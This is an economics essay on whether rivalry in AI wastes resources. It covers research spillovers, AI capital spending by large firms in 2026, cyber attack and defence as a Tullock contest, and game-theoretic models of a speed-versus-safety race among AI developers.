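Corchón expects a planner to stop contests that produce nothing of value, but thinks the planner may subsidise research contests. The main objection to treating AI spending as waste is that much of it is research, which creates spillovers, or benefits to others who did not pay for them. Engineers elsewhere read the papers, copy the ideas and hire the staff. A company cannot charge for most of this, which would by itself lead it to do less research than is best for everyone. Rivalry leads companies to do more, because some of what a company gains from research comes from its competitors. Whether there is too much research or too little depends on which effect is larger.

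Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured both effects among US firms. They worked out how close firms were to each other in two ways, by the kinds of technology they patent and by the industries they sell in. Two firms may hold similar patents but serve different customers, or serve the same customers with different technology. For each firm, they added up the research of all the others twice, giving more weight first to firms close to it in technology and then to firms close to it in the market. This let them compare how a firm fared when research grew among its technological neighbours and when it grew among its commercial rivals.

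An economic boom might raise research spending and profits together without one causing the other. "Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" therefore uses changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter how much firms spend on research for reasons largely unrelated to their prospects. It finds that the knowledge firms gained from each other's research clearly outweighed the business they lost to rivals, and that the gross return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

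Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and to 1,985 firms. They estimated the return on additional research at 57.7 percent for society and 13.6 percent for the firm, a ratio of about four, up from about three. By these estimates, firms do too little research, and a rivalry that makes them do more could benefit the public even if the firms gain nothing.

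The study also contains evidence of contests. A firm's market value and patenting both fell when its commercial rivals did more research. A 10 percent rise in rivals' research also went with a 5.4 percent rise in the firm's own research spending relative to its sales. Firms in an arms race would be expected to respond this way, though research has other effects too.

The objection is strong for research in general but weaker for AI. When Lucking and colleagues used the tax changes in their estimates, the link between spillovers and market value shrank by two thirds, so some of the apparent benefit may reflect good news that reached a whole field at once. Their sample ends before the AI boom and measures research budgets, while AI companies also spend heavily on buildings and chips, which outsiders learn little from. The returns are also averages across the economy, and the extra research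 that a close race provokes may often repeat what a rival is doing in secret. However, knowledge spreads easily from AI companies because staff change jobs, some developers publish their models, and competitors use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### One formula for both effects

Let X be the resources that the rivals use up and s the benefit to customers and third parties from each unit. The net effect on society is

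(s − 1)X

The prize is left out of the calculation because somebody wins it whatever the rivals spend. Two rivals competing for a prize of 100 spend 50 in total, so X is 50 if none of that is a transfer. If s is 0.3, the public gains 15 and society loses 35 overall. If s is 1.4, the public gains 70 and society gains 20 overall. The rivals' odds are even in both cases, so spending that cancels out is not necessarily wasteful.

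The percentages from Lucking and colleagues cannot be used as s because they are rates of return, while s has to include all the benefits over the whole time the knowledge remains useful. Also, s is unlikely to be constant. Suppose the first 25 units of spending bring the public 2 each and the next 25 bring 0.5 each. The average is 1.25, and society gains a net 12.5 from the contest. If both rivals halved their spending, society would gain 25. A contest can therefore benefit society overall and still be too large, so even a high average return does not show whether rivals should slow down.

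### Cyber attack and defence

Computer security is a hard case for this formula because the value of s depends heavily on the comparison. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models AI in cyber attack and defence as a Tullock contest over whether a break-in succeeds. Suppose attackers have a weight of 1 and defenders a weight of 4, so that one attack in five succeeds. If AI triples the attackers' weight to 3, the success rate rises to 3/7, or 43 percent. If defenders then triple their own weight to 12, the rate falls back to 20 percent, and both sides have spent money without changing the number of break-ins.

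The defenders' spending stopped 23 attacks in every hundred compared with a world in which only the attackers had AI, but achieved nothing compared with a world in which both sides had held back. A hospital facing criminal gangs should use the first comparison, since it cannot negotiate a truce with them. The second comparison is also relevant to two governments that build tools to break into each other's networks, since they might in principle both stop.

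Bono adds that attackers direct their AI at whatever defences they find, which makes each unit of defence less effective. If each unit loses half its effect, defenders need twice as much AI to bring the rate back to 20 percent. Defence can even encourage attackers to invest, because it gives their AI more to wear down. Where the loss is small, though, moderate defence makes AI attacks unprofitable and attackers give them up. Bono derives these results from assumed curves, not from records of real attacks, so it is unclear which situation most defenders are in.

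The benefit to third parties also varies with the kind of defence. Attackers look for the target with the best expected return, so a company that strengthens its own systems may only divert them to another company. Its spending benefits the company itself a lot but has a low or even negative s. If companies share what they know about current attacks, all of them can recognise an attack sooner, and a company that contributes nothing may also benefit. Bono concludes that companies spend too much on private defence and too little on shared warnings, though he argues this informally and does not prove it for a market with many defenders. In his account, shared warnings help less when attackers get in through a trusted software supplier, because the break-in reaches the supplier's customers automatically and the warnings can only help them notice what the attackers do next.

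## How much AI investment is wasted

Whether rivalry in AI wastes money depends on how much the rivals spend and how much customers and third parties gain from each dollar. Publicly traded companies must report their spending, but economists have to infer the gains. Two studies from mid-2026 reached very different conclusions about much the same investment boom.

### Spending and revenue in late 2026

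Most of the money goes into data centres and the chips inside them, and four American firms spend most of it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with Financial Times figures for cash flows and Microsoft's quarterly spending, taken from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments.

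| Company | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October | Spending, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

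Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the quarter's $78.7 billion. Investors disliked the results, and the four firms lost almost $900 billion of market value. Amazon and Google nevertheless told investors to expect considerably more spending in 2027. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud firms will spend $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

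The companies that develop the leading AI models rent much of this capacity. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its net loss of $104 billion over the same period is misleading because most of it reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating loss, which excludes that effect, was $693 million in the first half of the year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026).

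OpenAI is losing far more on its operations than Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives OpenAI's third-quarter revenue as $10 billion and its operating loss as $10.9 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for OpenAI's quarterly loss. The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

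OpenAI's growth has also stalled. At the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). When the $50 billion figure appeared in October, it was $20 billion lower than what the company had told investors a month before (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026)). OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, reported in CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026)). It also expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027.

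### A model in which firms build too much

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, concludes that firms are investing more in AI than its benefits to society justify. In the paper's model, firms overinvest because they are competing for a few dominant positions and, as in Tullock's contest, each ignores how its own investment lowers its rivals' chances.

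Firms in the model can gain a head start by committing money before anyone knows how productive AI will be. A firm that waited two years could match its data centres to actual sales, but a rival might have taken the dominant position by then. This rush makes a bust more likely, and only a strong rise in productivity can sustain the boom.

Debt makes the bust worse. A firm that has borrowed must repay even if its revenue disappoints, and may have to sell chips and servers to do so. Few buyers outside the industry want such specialised hardware, and those inside it are likely to be short of money at the same time. Prices then collapse, and losses are larger when firms have borrowed more.

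Circular financing, in which a supplier buys a stake in a customer that commits to buying from it, spreads losses between companies. According to a 2025 article in Quartz, Nvidia owned more than 5 percent of CoreWeave, a start-up that rents out Nvidia's chips, and had agreed to buy more than $6 billion of its capacity. CoreWeave had borrowed $7.5 billion against its data centres and chips, and its contracts with OpenAI were worth about $22.4 billion. If OpenAI could not pay, CoreWeave might fail to repay its lenders, and Nvidia could lose a customer and much of the value of its stake.

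The paper calibrates its model with company accounts and publicly disclosed deals. In its baseline, which it calls conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, the point at which the last dollar invested brings society one dollar of benefit. If demand is less elastic, they invest about three times that level. The four large firms plan to invest roughly $730 billion in total in 2026. If these multiples held for those plans, the excess would be about $240 billion in the baseline and about $490 billion if demand is less elastic.

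The waste is smaller than the excess investment, because a data centre that should not have been built is still of some use. If the benefit of each extra dollar falls steadily from one dollar at the efficient level of investment to 50 cents at the actual level, society loses an average of 25 cents on each excess dollar. The total loss would be about $60 billion of the $730 billion, or 8 percent.

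The data behind the model are uneven. The bank's annual report, summarised by Quartz (2026), warned that the terms of circular deals are often poorly disclosed and that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) sorts the best-known deals by legal weight and classes OpenAI's $300 billion agreement with Oracle as a reported contract with undisclosed terms. It warns that popular totals, such as $800 billion for the whole network of deals, add signed contracts to much weaker items. These data problems probably affect the model's estimate of how a failure would spread more than they affect the multiple of 1.5.

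### What drives the multiple

Demand is elastic when a price cut brings in many more purchases. To see why this matters, suppose four cloud firms each own 25 units of computing capacity and together earn $100. One of them pays $10 for another 25 units, which raises its share of capacity to 40 percent. The added capacity lowers prices.

| | More elastic demand | Less elastic demand |
|---|---|---|
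| Industry revenue afterwards | $115 | $105 |
| Revenue of the firm that built (was $25) | $46 | $42 |
| Revenue of its three rivals (was $75) | $69 | $63 |
| Builder's gain after the $10 cost | $11 | $7 |
| Industry's gain after the $10 cost | $5 | −$5 |

The firm builds in both cases. When demand is less elastic, the firm takes most of its new revenue from its rivals, and the industry as a whole loses money.

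Customers gain from the same investment. In the less elastic case, the price of a unit falls from $1 to 84 cents, which saves them $16 on the 100 units they were already buying. This is more than the industry loses, so the investment produces a net gain once customers are included. The multiple therefore depends heavily on whose gains count as a benefit to society.

The paper's result also depends on its assumption that a few winners take most of the market. If many firms can survive by serving different customers, a rival's data centre harms them less and they have less reason to rush. AI sales do not look winner-take-most yet. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters, and Anthropic's rose from about $11.6 billion to $17 billion, without either company driving the other out.

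The paper's abstract and summary describe only forces that increase investment. Neither mentions knowledge spillovers from AI research, which by themselves would reduce investment. Some of the losses in a bust are also transfers, since a start-up that buys chips at a fire sale gains part of what the seller loses.

Other economists at the bank were less worried. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but thought the boom could last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations.

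### What the investment implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, read the same boom as a sign that AI is extremely productive. They assume that large firms do not, taken together, destroy value. They then ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to break even. Their data cover Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and the calculation has four steps:

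1. The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022. If AI equipment lasts four years, a quarter of it wears out each year. Spending of $155 billion that only replaced worn-out equipment implies a stock worth $620 billion.
2. In the model, the stock that firms want grows in proportion to productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of 2.7, they want about $1,670 billion of equipment, which is about $1,050 billion more than they had.
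3. They must also replace what wears out. That costs $155 billion in the first year and about $420 billion in each of the next three, because the stock is now larger.
4. The total comes to about $2,450 billion, which matches the five firms' actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027.

If the gain is smaller than 2.7, the firms are losing money on their investments. Wachter and Wachter calculate that a gain of 2.7 alone would raise US economic output by about 5 percentage points by 2030. They also allow for one or two further gains of the same size, and with two the increase reaches 58 points. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

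The factor of 2.7 is uncertain because the estimate for 2027, $1,090 billion, makes up 44 percent of the total, and no firm had issued formal guidance for that year. The factor would fall to about 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matched 2026, or to about 2.3 if equipment lasted six years instead of four. Neither change would overturn the conclusion that managers expect a very large gain.

The bigger difficulty is that managers may be wrong or may be racing their rivals, and Wachter and Wachter themselves raise both possibilities. They compare a possible bubble to the late 1990s, when telecom firms laid fibre-optic cables for customers who did not come. They also cite Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 1980 that firms in a winner-take-all research race invest more than is best for them as a group.

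To check how much the race matters, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required gain is still large for every firm, ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This check is only partial, because a firm that expects to take its rivals' customers needs more computers even if the technology has not improved. They also note that the true gain could be larger than 2.7, because cautious managers or firms protecting a monopoly would invest too little.

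### Why both readings fit

Total AI spending depends on at least two unknowns, the productivity that firms expect and the extra amount they spend because of rivals, so the total alone isn't enough to work out either one. Putting the multiples from *The AI investment race* into Wachter and Wachter's formula shows how, for the same total, a higher estimate of one means a lower estimate of the other.

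| Spending compared with the efficient level | Share of spending that is excess | Productivity gain needed to justify the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 2.7 times |
| 1.5 times | One third | 1.9 times |
| 3 times | Two thirds | 1.2 times |

All three rows imply the same budgets, so budgets alone cannot show which row is right. This is Smith's identification problem, which also affected tests of Richardson's equations. The middle row shows that the two studies need not contradict each other, because AI could nearly double the productivity of this equipment and firms could still overbuild by half. Choosing between the rows requires evidence about why the firms invest and what the investment returns.

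### Rivals or customers

Executives mostly cite customer demand to explain their budgets. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that AI is "a once in a lifetime opportunity". He said it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that Amazon did not have that option. His remark is consistent with hurrying to serve customers and with hurrying to beat rivals. Fitzgerald, who tracks mentions of superintelligence, found none in the third-quarter results of Amazon or Google.

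Some analysts think fear drives more of the spending than the executives admit. Goswami's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) describes a trap like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each large firm's best choice is to invest heavily whatever the others do. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls the cloud firms' spending partly defensive, because a firm that holds back may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. It adds that defensive spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns little.

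Spending too much can also bankrupt a company, at least a smaller one. In February 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that if he bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could save him from bankruptcy (*AI Capex Arms Race*). But Anthropic has since taken on large obligations. Its long-term commitments, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, and about half falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That half averages more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

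All four large firms raised their 2026 budgets between January and July, which could have been a response to each other or to growing customer demand. Their customers were buying more, and in the third quarter sales grew by 39 percent at Amazon's cloud division and by 48 percent at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft lowered its budget by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Separating the two motives would require cases in which a rival announced a large increase while a firm's own customer orders stayed flat.

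Demand for computing capacity comes partly from the race itself. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on capacity it has promised to OpenAI (2 gigawatts) and Anthropic (5 gigawatts). Amazon can truthfully say it is building to meet orders, but each of those companies wants capacity partly because the other is getting it. If one dropped out, Amazon might lose a large customer just as the other had less reason to hurry.

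### Signs of a return

Prices are falling, which is the clearest benefit to customers. OpenAI priced GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine high-volume work, 50 percent below two other models in its range. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. These company statements about single products do not measure how fast the price of a given level of ability is falling across the market. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* lists price cuts among the causes of OpenAI's revenue growth, so demand is probably elastic. New models arrived at the same time, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it favours the multiple of 1.5 over the multiple of 3.

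Capacity appears to be in use. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026, while its revenue rose by about 1,200 percent. It earned about $1.77 of revenue per dollar of that spending, up from about 58 cents a year earlier. Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from taking business from OpenAI, but the two companies' combined revenue also rose, from about $18 billion in the second quarter to $27 billion in the third.

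The returns also depend on how long the hardware lasts. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simple payback condition:

AI revenue in a year ≥ CapEx/L + Opex + rK

To break even on AI equipment, a firm needs enough revenue each year to cover the purchase price spread over the equipment's life, the running costs and the cost of capital. Suppose a firm buys $100 billion of servers and pays 10 percent a year for its capital. If the servers last six years, it needs $26.7 billion of revenue a year before it pays for electricity or staff. If they last four years, it needs $35 billion. Google assumes six years for most servers, and Wachter and Wachter assume four. The large cloud firms had earlier lengthened their assumptions from four years to five or six, which reduced their reported costs, but Amazon later shortened its assumption. Neither the four-year nor the six-year assumption has been fully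 tested, because most of the AI servers now in use are less than four years old.

Current profits are a weak guide to how much AI investment is wasted. Microsoft's operating profit rose by 21 percent in the third quarter, but most of the cost of its new servers will reach its accounts in later years. Google's management conceded that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links do. Google is spending partly to keep users it already had, and in the contest model that kind of spending produces the least new value.

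The profits of the firms that buy AI would be better evidence of how much investment is wasted, but the available evidence is indirect. More than half of Fortune 500 companies each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. They presumably expected to gain more than they paid, though a bank may also buy AI tools because a competing bank has them.

More output from AI does not always lead to more finished product. Anthropic reports that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but its revenue per employee grew far less, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. The measures cover different periods, and revenue depends on much besides code. Still, if the value of the code had grown as much as its volume, the gain should show up somewhere in a software company's results. The figures come from a share-sale prospectus,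 in which Anthropic had an incentive to look productive.

### Where the waste is likely to be

Data centres are probably overbuilt, but most of the money spent on them is unlikely to be lost. Buildings, power supplies and cooling can serve any kind of computing, and Google expects its data centres to last between seven and 40 years. About 65 percent of its recent investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, where the money is more at risk. On the earlier assumptions, a multiple of 1.5 would mean a loss of about 8 percent of the money. The loss would be much larger if sales fell short of expectations and specialised chips stood idle, which is a real possibility given that OpenAI has missed its projections.

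Duplicated training runs are the strongest example of waste, although no company publishes enough about its training to measure how much is wasted. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion training models with similar abilities. The first $10 billion creates the technology, and the other $30 billion buys competition and some insurance against one company's failure. Competition does lower prices, since OpenAI would have less reason to halve a price if it had no rivals, but each additional competitor lowers them by less than the one before. AI companies avoid some duplication by imitating each other's models. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, and some of this was probably distillation by other AI companies.

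There may also be a longer-term cost. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that groups of companies linked by circular deals could keep their customers even after better alternatives appeared, because switching would be too costly. The argument assumes that AI capabilities will stop improving, which had not happened by late 2026. If they do, part of the duplicated spending will have bought market power, and customers will pay for it through higher prices.

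Bidding for staff probably wastes the least per dollar, because most of a higher salary is a transfer from the company to the employee. Companies have a strong reason to bid when each employee brings in $6.6 million of revenue, as at Anthropic. The indirect losses from interrupted work and talent drawn out of other fields are hard to measure, but they are probably much smaller than the salaries.

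## Speed against safety: which game the AI race is

Rivals in AI can move faster by spending more money or by giving up some safety. A company that wants to release a model a month earlier can rent more computing power or drop a month of testing. Wasted money mainly hurts investors, but an unsafe AI system could harm people who never took part in the race. Whether rivals can avoid that harm depends partly on which game they are playing, which is not always a prisoner's dilemma.

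### A race that a careless team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Much later work builds on the paper, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

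A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A disaster gives every team 0. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n with n teams. The gain equals the cost when

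s = μ/(en)

or when s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as teams or enmity increase, and rises with μ, because cutting corners then brings a smaller advantage relative to differences in skill. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
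|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The leader then only has to make sure that the second team gains nothing by undercutting it on safety. With a lead of Δ and an enmity of e, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, so closer races are more dangerous. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 permits a safety level of 0.3, which brings a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 permits complete safety.

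Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that information about rivals can make a race more or less dangerous. States have less reason to hurry if they discover they are far apart, and more if they discover they are level. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

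The percentages in the table follow from assumed numbers and are not forecasts. They depend heavily on enmity, which the model caps at 1, so a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster. Teams that hated each other enough to prefer a disaster would take even less care. A team that regards human extinction as far worse than a rival's victory has an enmity close to 0 and takes more care. The model also has a single winner, whose safety level alone determines the risk of disaster for everyone, and each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount.

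Companies seem to face some trade-off between speed and safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20 percent of its compute to a team working on alignment, or making AI systems act as their developers intend. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

But safety work need not slow research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra compute for safety from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. In Gan's baseline, this shift cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. A company in a close race may still refuse to make the shift, because customers' money pays for its next model.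 Gan's company has a committed stock of compute, so the model leaves out most of that pressure.

### Racing at an expected loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of firms affects the choice between speed and safety. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

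They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

For example, suppose the first firm to build AGI safely wins 100, the others get 0, and a disaster leaves everyone at −100. All firms have the same chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent plus 5 percentage points for each firm in the race.

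| Firms | Risk of disaster | Expected result for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 35% | −22 |

With five firms, each expects to lose 22. If one dropped out, the other four would still run a 30 percent risk, and the firm that left would expect to lose 30 with no chance of the prize, so it stays. In an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda also says that firms race at a loss because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

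The cutoff also changes what limits on compute would achieve. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer in a market with few firms, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety, but they add to the danger in a crowded market. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A firm can also help by committing convincingly to caution, because its competitors should respond by slowing down.

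A government project that puts safety ahead of speed could also help, by offering a safer route to AGI and making private firms more cautious, but only if it keeps that priority. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, instead proposed a public programme to win the race to AGI. Consolidation also has drawbacks outside the model, since competition has helped to lower the price of AI, and a merger between American firms would not remove their Chinese rivals.

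### Three games from one set of payoffs

The payoffs in the last example can also show which game two rivals are playing. If A and B both hold back, they share the benefits equally and each gets 50. If only one races, it wins 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each wins half the time. A disaster still leaves everyone at −100. Each cell below gives A's expected payoff first and B's second.

If racing carries a 10 percent risk, a lone racer gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80.

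| 10% risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −10, 80 |
| **A races** | 80, −10 | 35, 35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B, although both prefer 50 to 35.

At a risk of 40 percent, a lone racer gets only 20.

| 40% risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −40, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, −40 | −10, −10 |

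If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because 50 is more than 20. If B races, A still prefers to race, because losing 10 is better than losing 40. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance of B racing is below one half.

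The third game arises when a second racer greatly increases the danger, for example if the risk is 20 percent when one side races and 55 percent when both do.

| 20% or 55% risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | −20, 60 |
| **A races** | 60, −20 | −32.5, −32.5 |

This is a game of chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each side wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so in the stable outcomes one races and the other holds back. If neither can tell what the other will do, each races 44 percent of the time, and both race about one time in five.

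With these payoffs, a lone racer does better than a sharer only while the risk is below 25 percent. If a lone racer's risk is 20 percent, the game becomes chicken only if the risk when both race is above 47 percent. Two developers who each ran an independent risk of 20 percent would create a combined risk of 36 percent, so the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. It therefore becomes chicken only if rivalry makes each racer considerably less careful, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the risk were 40 percent with one racer and 70 percent with two, both sides would hold back whatever the other did.

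### How bad a disaster has to be

The 25 percent threshold depends on how bad a disaster is compared with how good winning is. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives a general rule. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, both measured against mutual restraint, then mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the risk of disaster passes 1/(1 + k). In the example, winning adds 50 to a sharer's payoff and a disaster subtracts 150, so k is 3 and the threshold is 25 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

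The size of the loss from coming second does not affect this threshold. That loss affects what a side does if it expects its rival to race, but it gives neither side a reason to break a truce that both are keeping. A reader of the post objected that the gain from winning might be larger than the loss from a disaster, for instance for a leader who expects advanced AI to extend his life. The threshold would then be above 50 percent.

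Two studies from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, find that the dangers of AI can make restraint possible between rivals. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each sabotages the other. Adding the threat of surprise weapons or first strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, while adding the cumulative risk of catastrophe can create conditions for cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that restraint can be stable when the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

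Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees about a race that has already started. Suppose B is certain to race and the risk of disaster is p whether one or both race. A loses D in a disaster; otherwise it gains 50 if it races and nothing if it holds back. A's expected payoff is then 50(1 − p) − pD if it races and −pD if it holds back. Racing is better by 50(1 − p), which does not depend on D. A will race however terrible the disaster is, because holding back does not reduce the risk. A larger D only makes it more likely that A races at an expected loss.

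Tan's result depends on its premises, because D affects the comparison again if B might still hold back, as the second table shows, or if A's own racing adds to the danger, as in the game of chicken. The disagreement with the RAND studies is therefore mostly about whether the race is already under way and whether one more racer makes it riskier.

Tan suggests sharing the prize. At a risk of 10 percent, if the winner had to give 40 of its 100 to the loser, a lone racer would get 44, less than the 50 from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a stag hunt. Sharing would be hard to enforce, however, because a winner that dominated everyone else could refuse to do it.

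The fullest account of when states would choose to stop is in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states either pause or race. A state that races multiplies its odds of winning but runs a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins. The cost of a disaster, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win, so that C = 2 means twice as bad as winning is good. Their formulas give the level that C must reach before a state pauses:

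| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty about who would win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first, with a winner's advantage 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One state ahead (88% likely to win if both pause): the leader | any cost | 1.4 |
| One state ahead: the follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

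In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states, both race if the cost is below 1.6, they are in a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause if it is above 8.9. When one state is ahead and the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A longer lead makes the follower harder to persuade, which is a problem for anyone who wants to widen the American lead and then negotiate a pause. The formulas probably overstate that effect, because they multiply a racing follower's odds by about 4.5 however far behind it is. A state without enough chips could not catch up so easily.

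The 15 percent risk is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys of researchers, whose answers vary widely. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI is also thin. It consists mainly of open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024, and it does not show how the leaders of either superpower would weigh a catastrophe against defeat.

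### The case for racing

The case for racing, usually made on behalf of the United States, depends on four premises: that coming second is intolerable, that the rival is unwilling to stop, that racing improves one's chances of coming first, and that the danger racing adds is smaller than the danger of losing.

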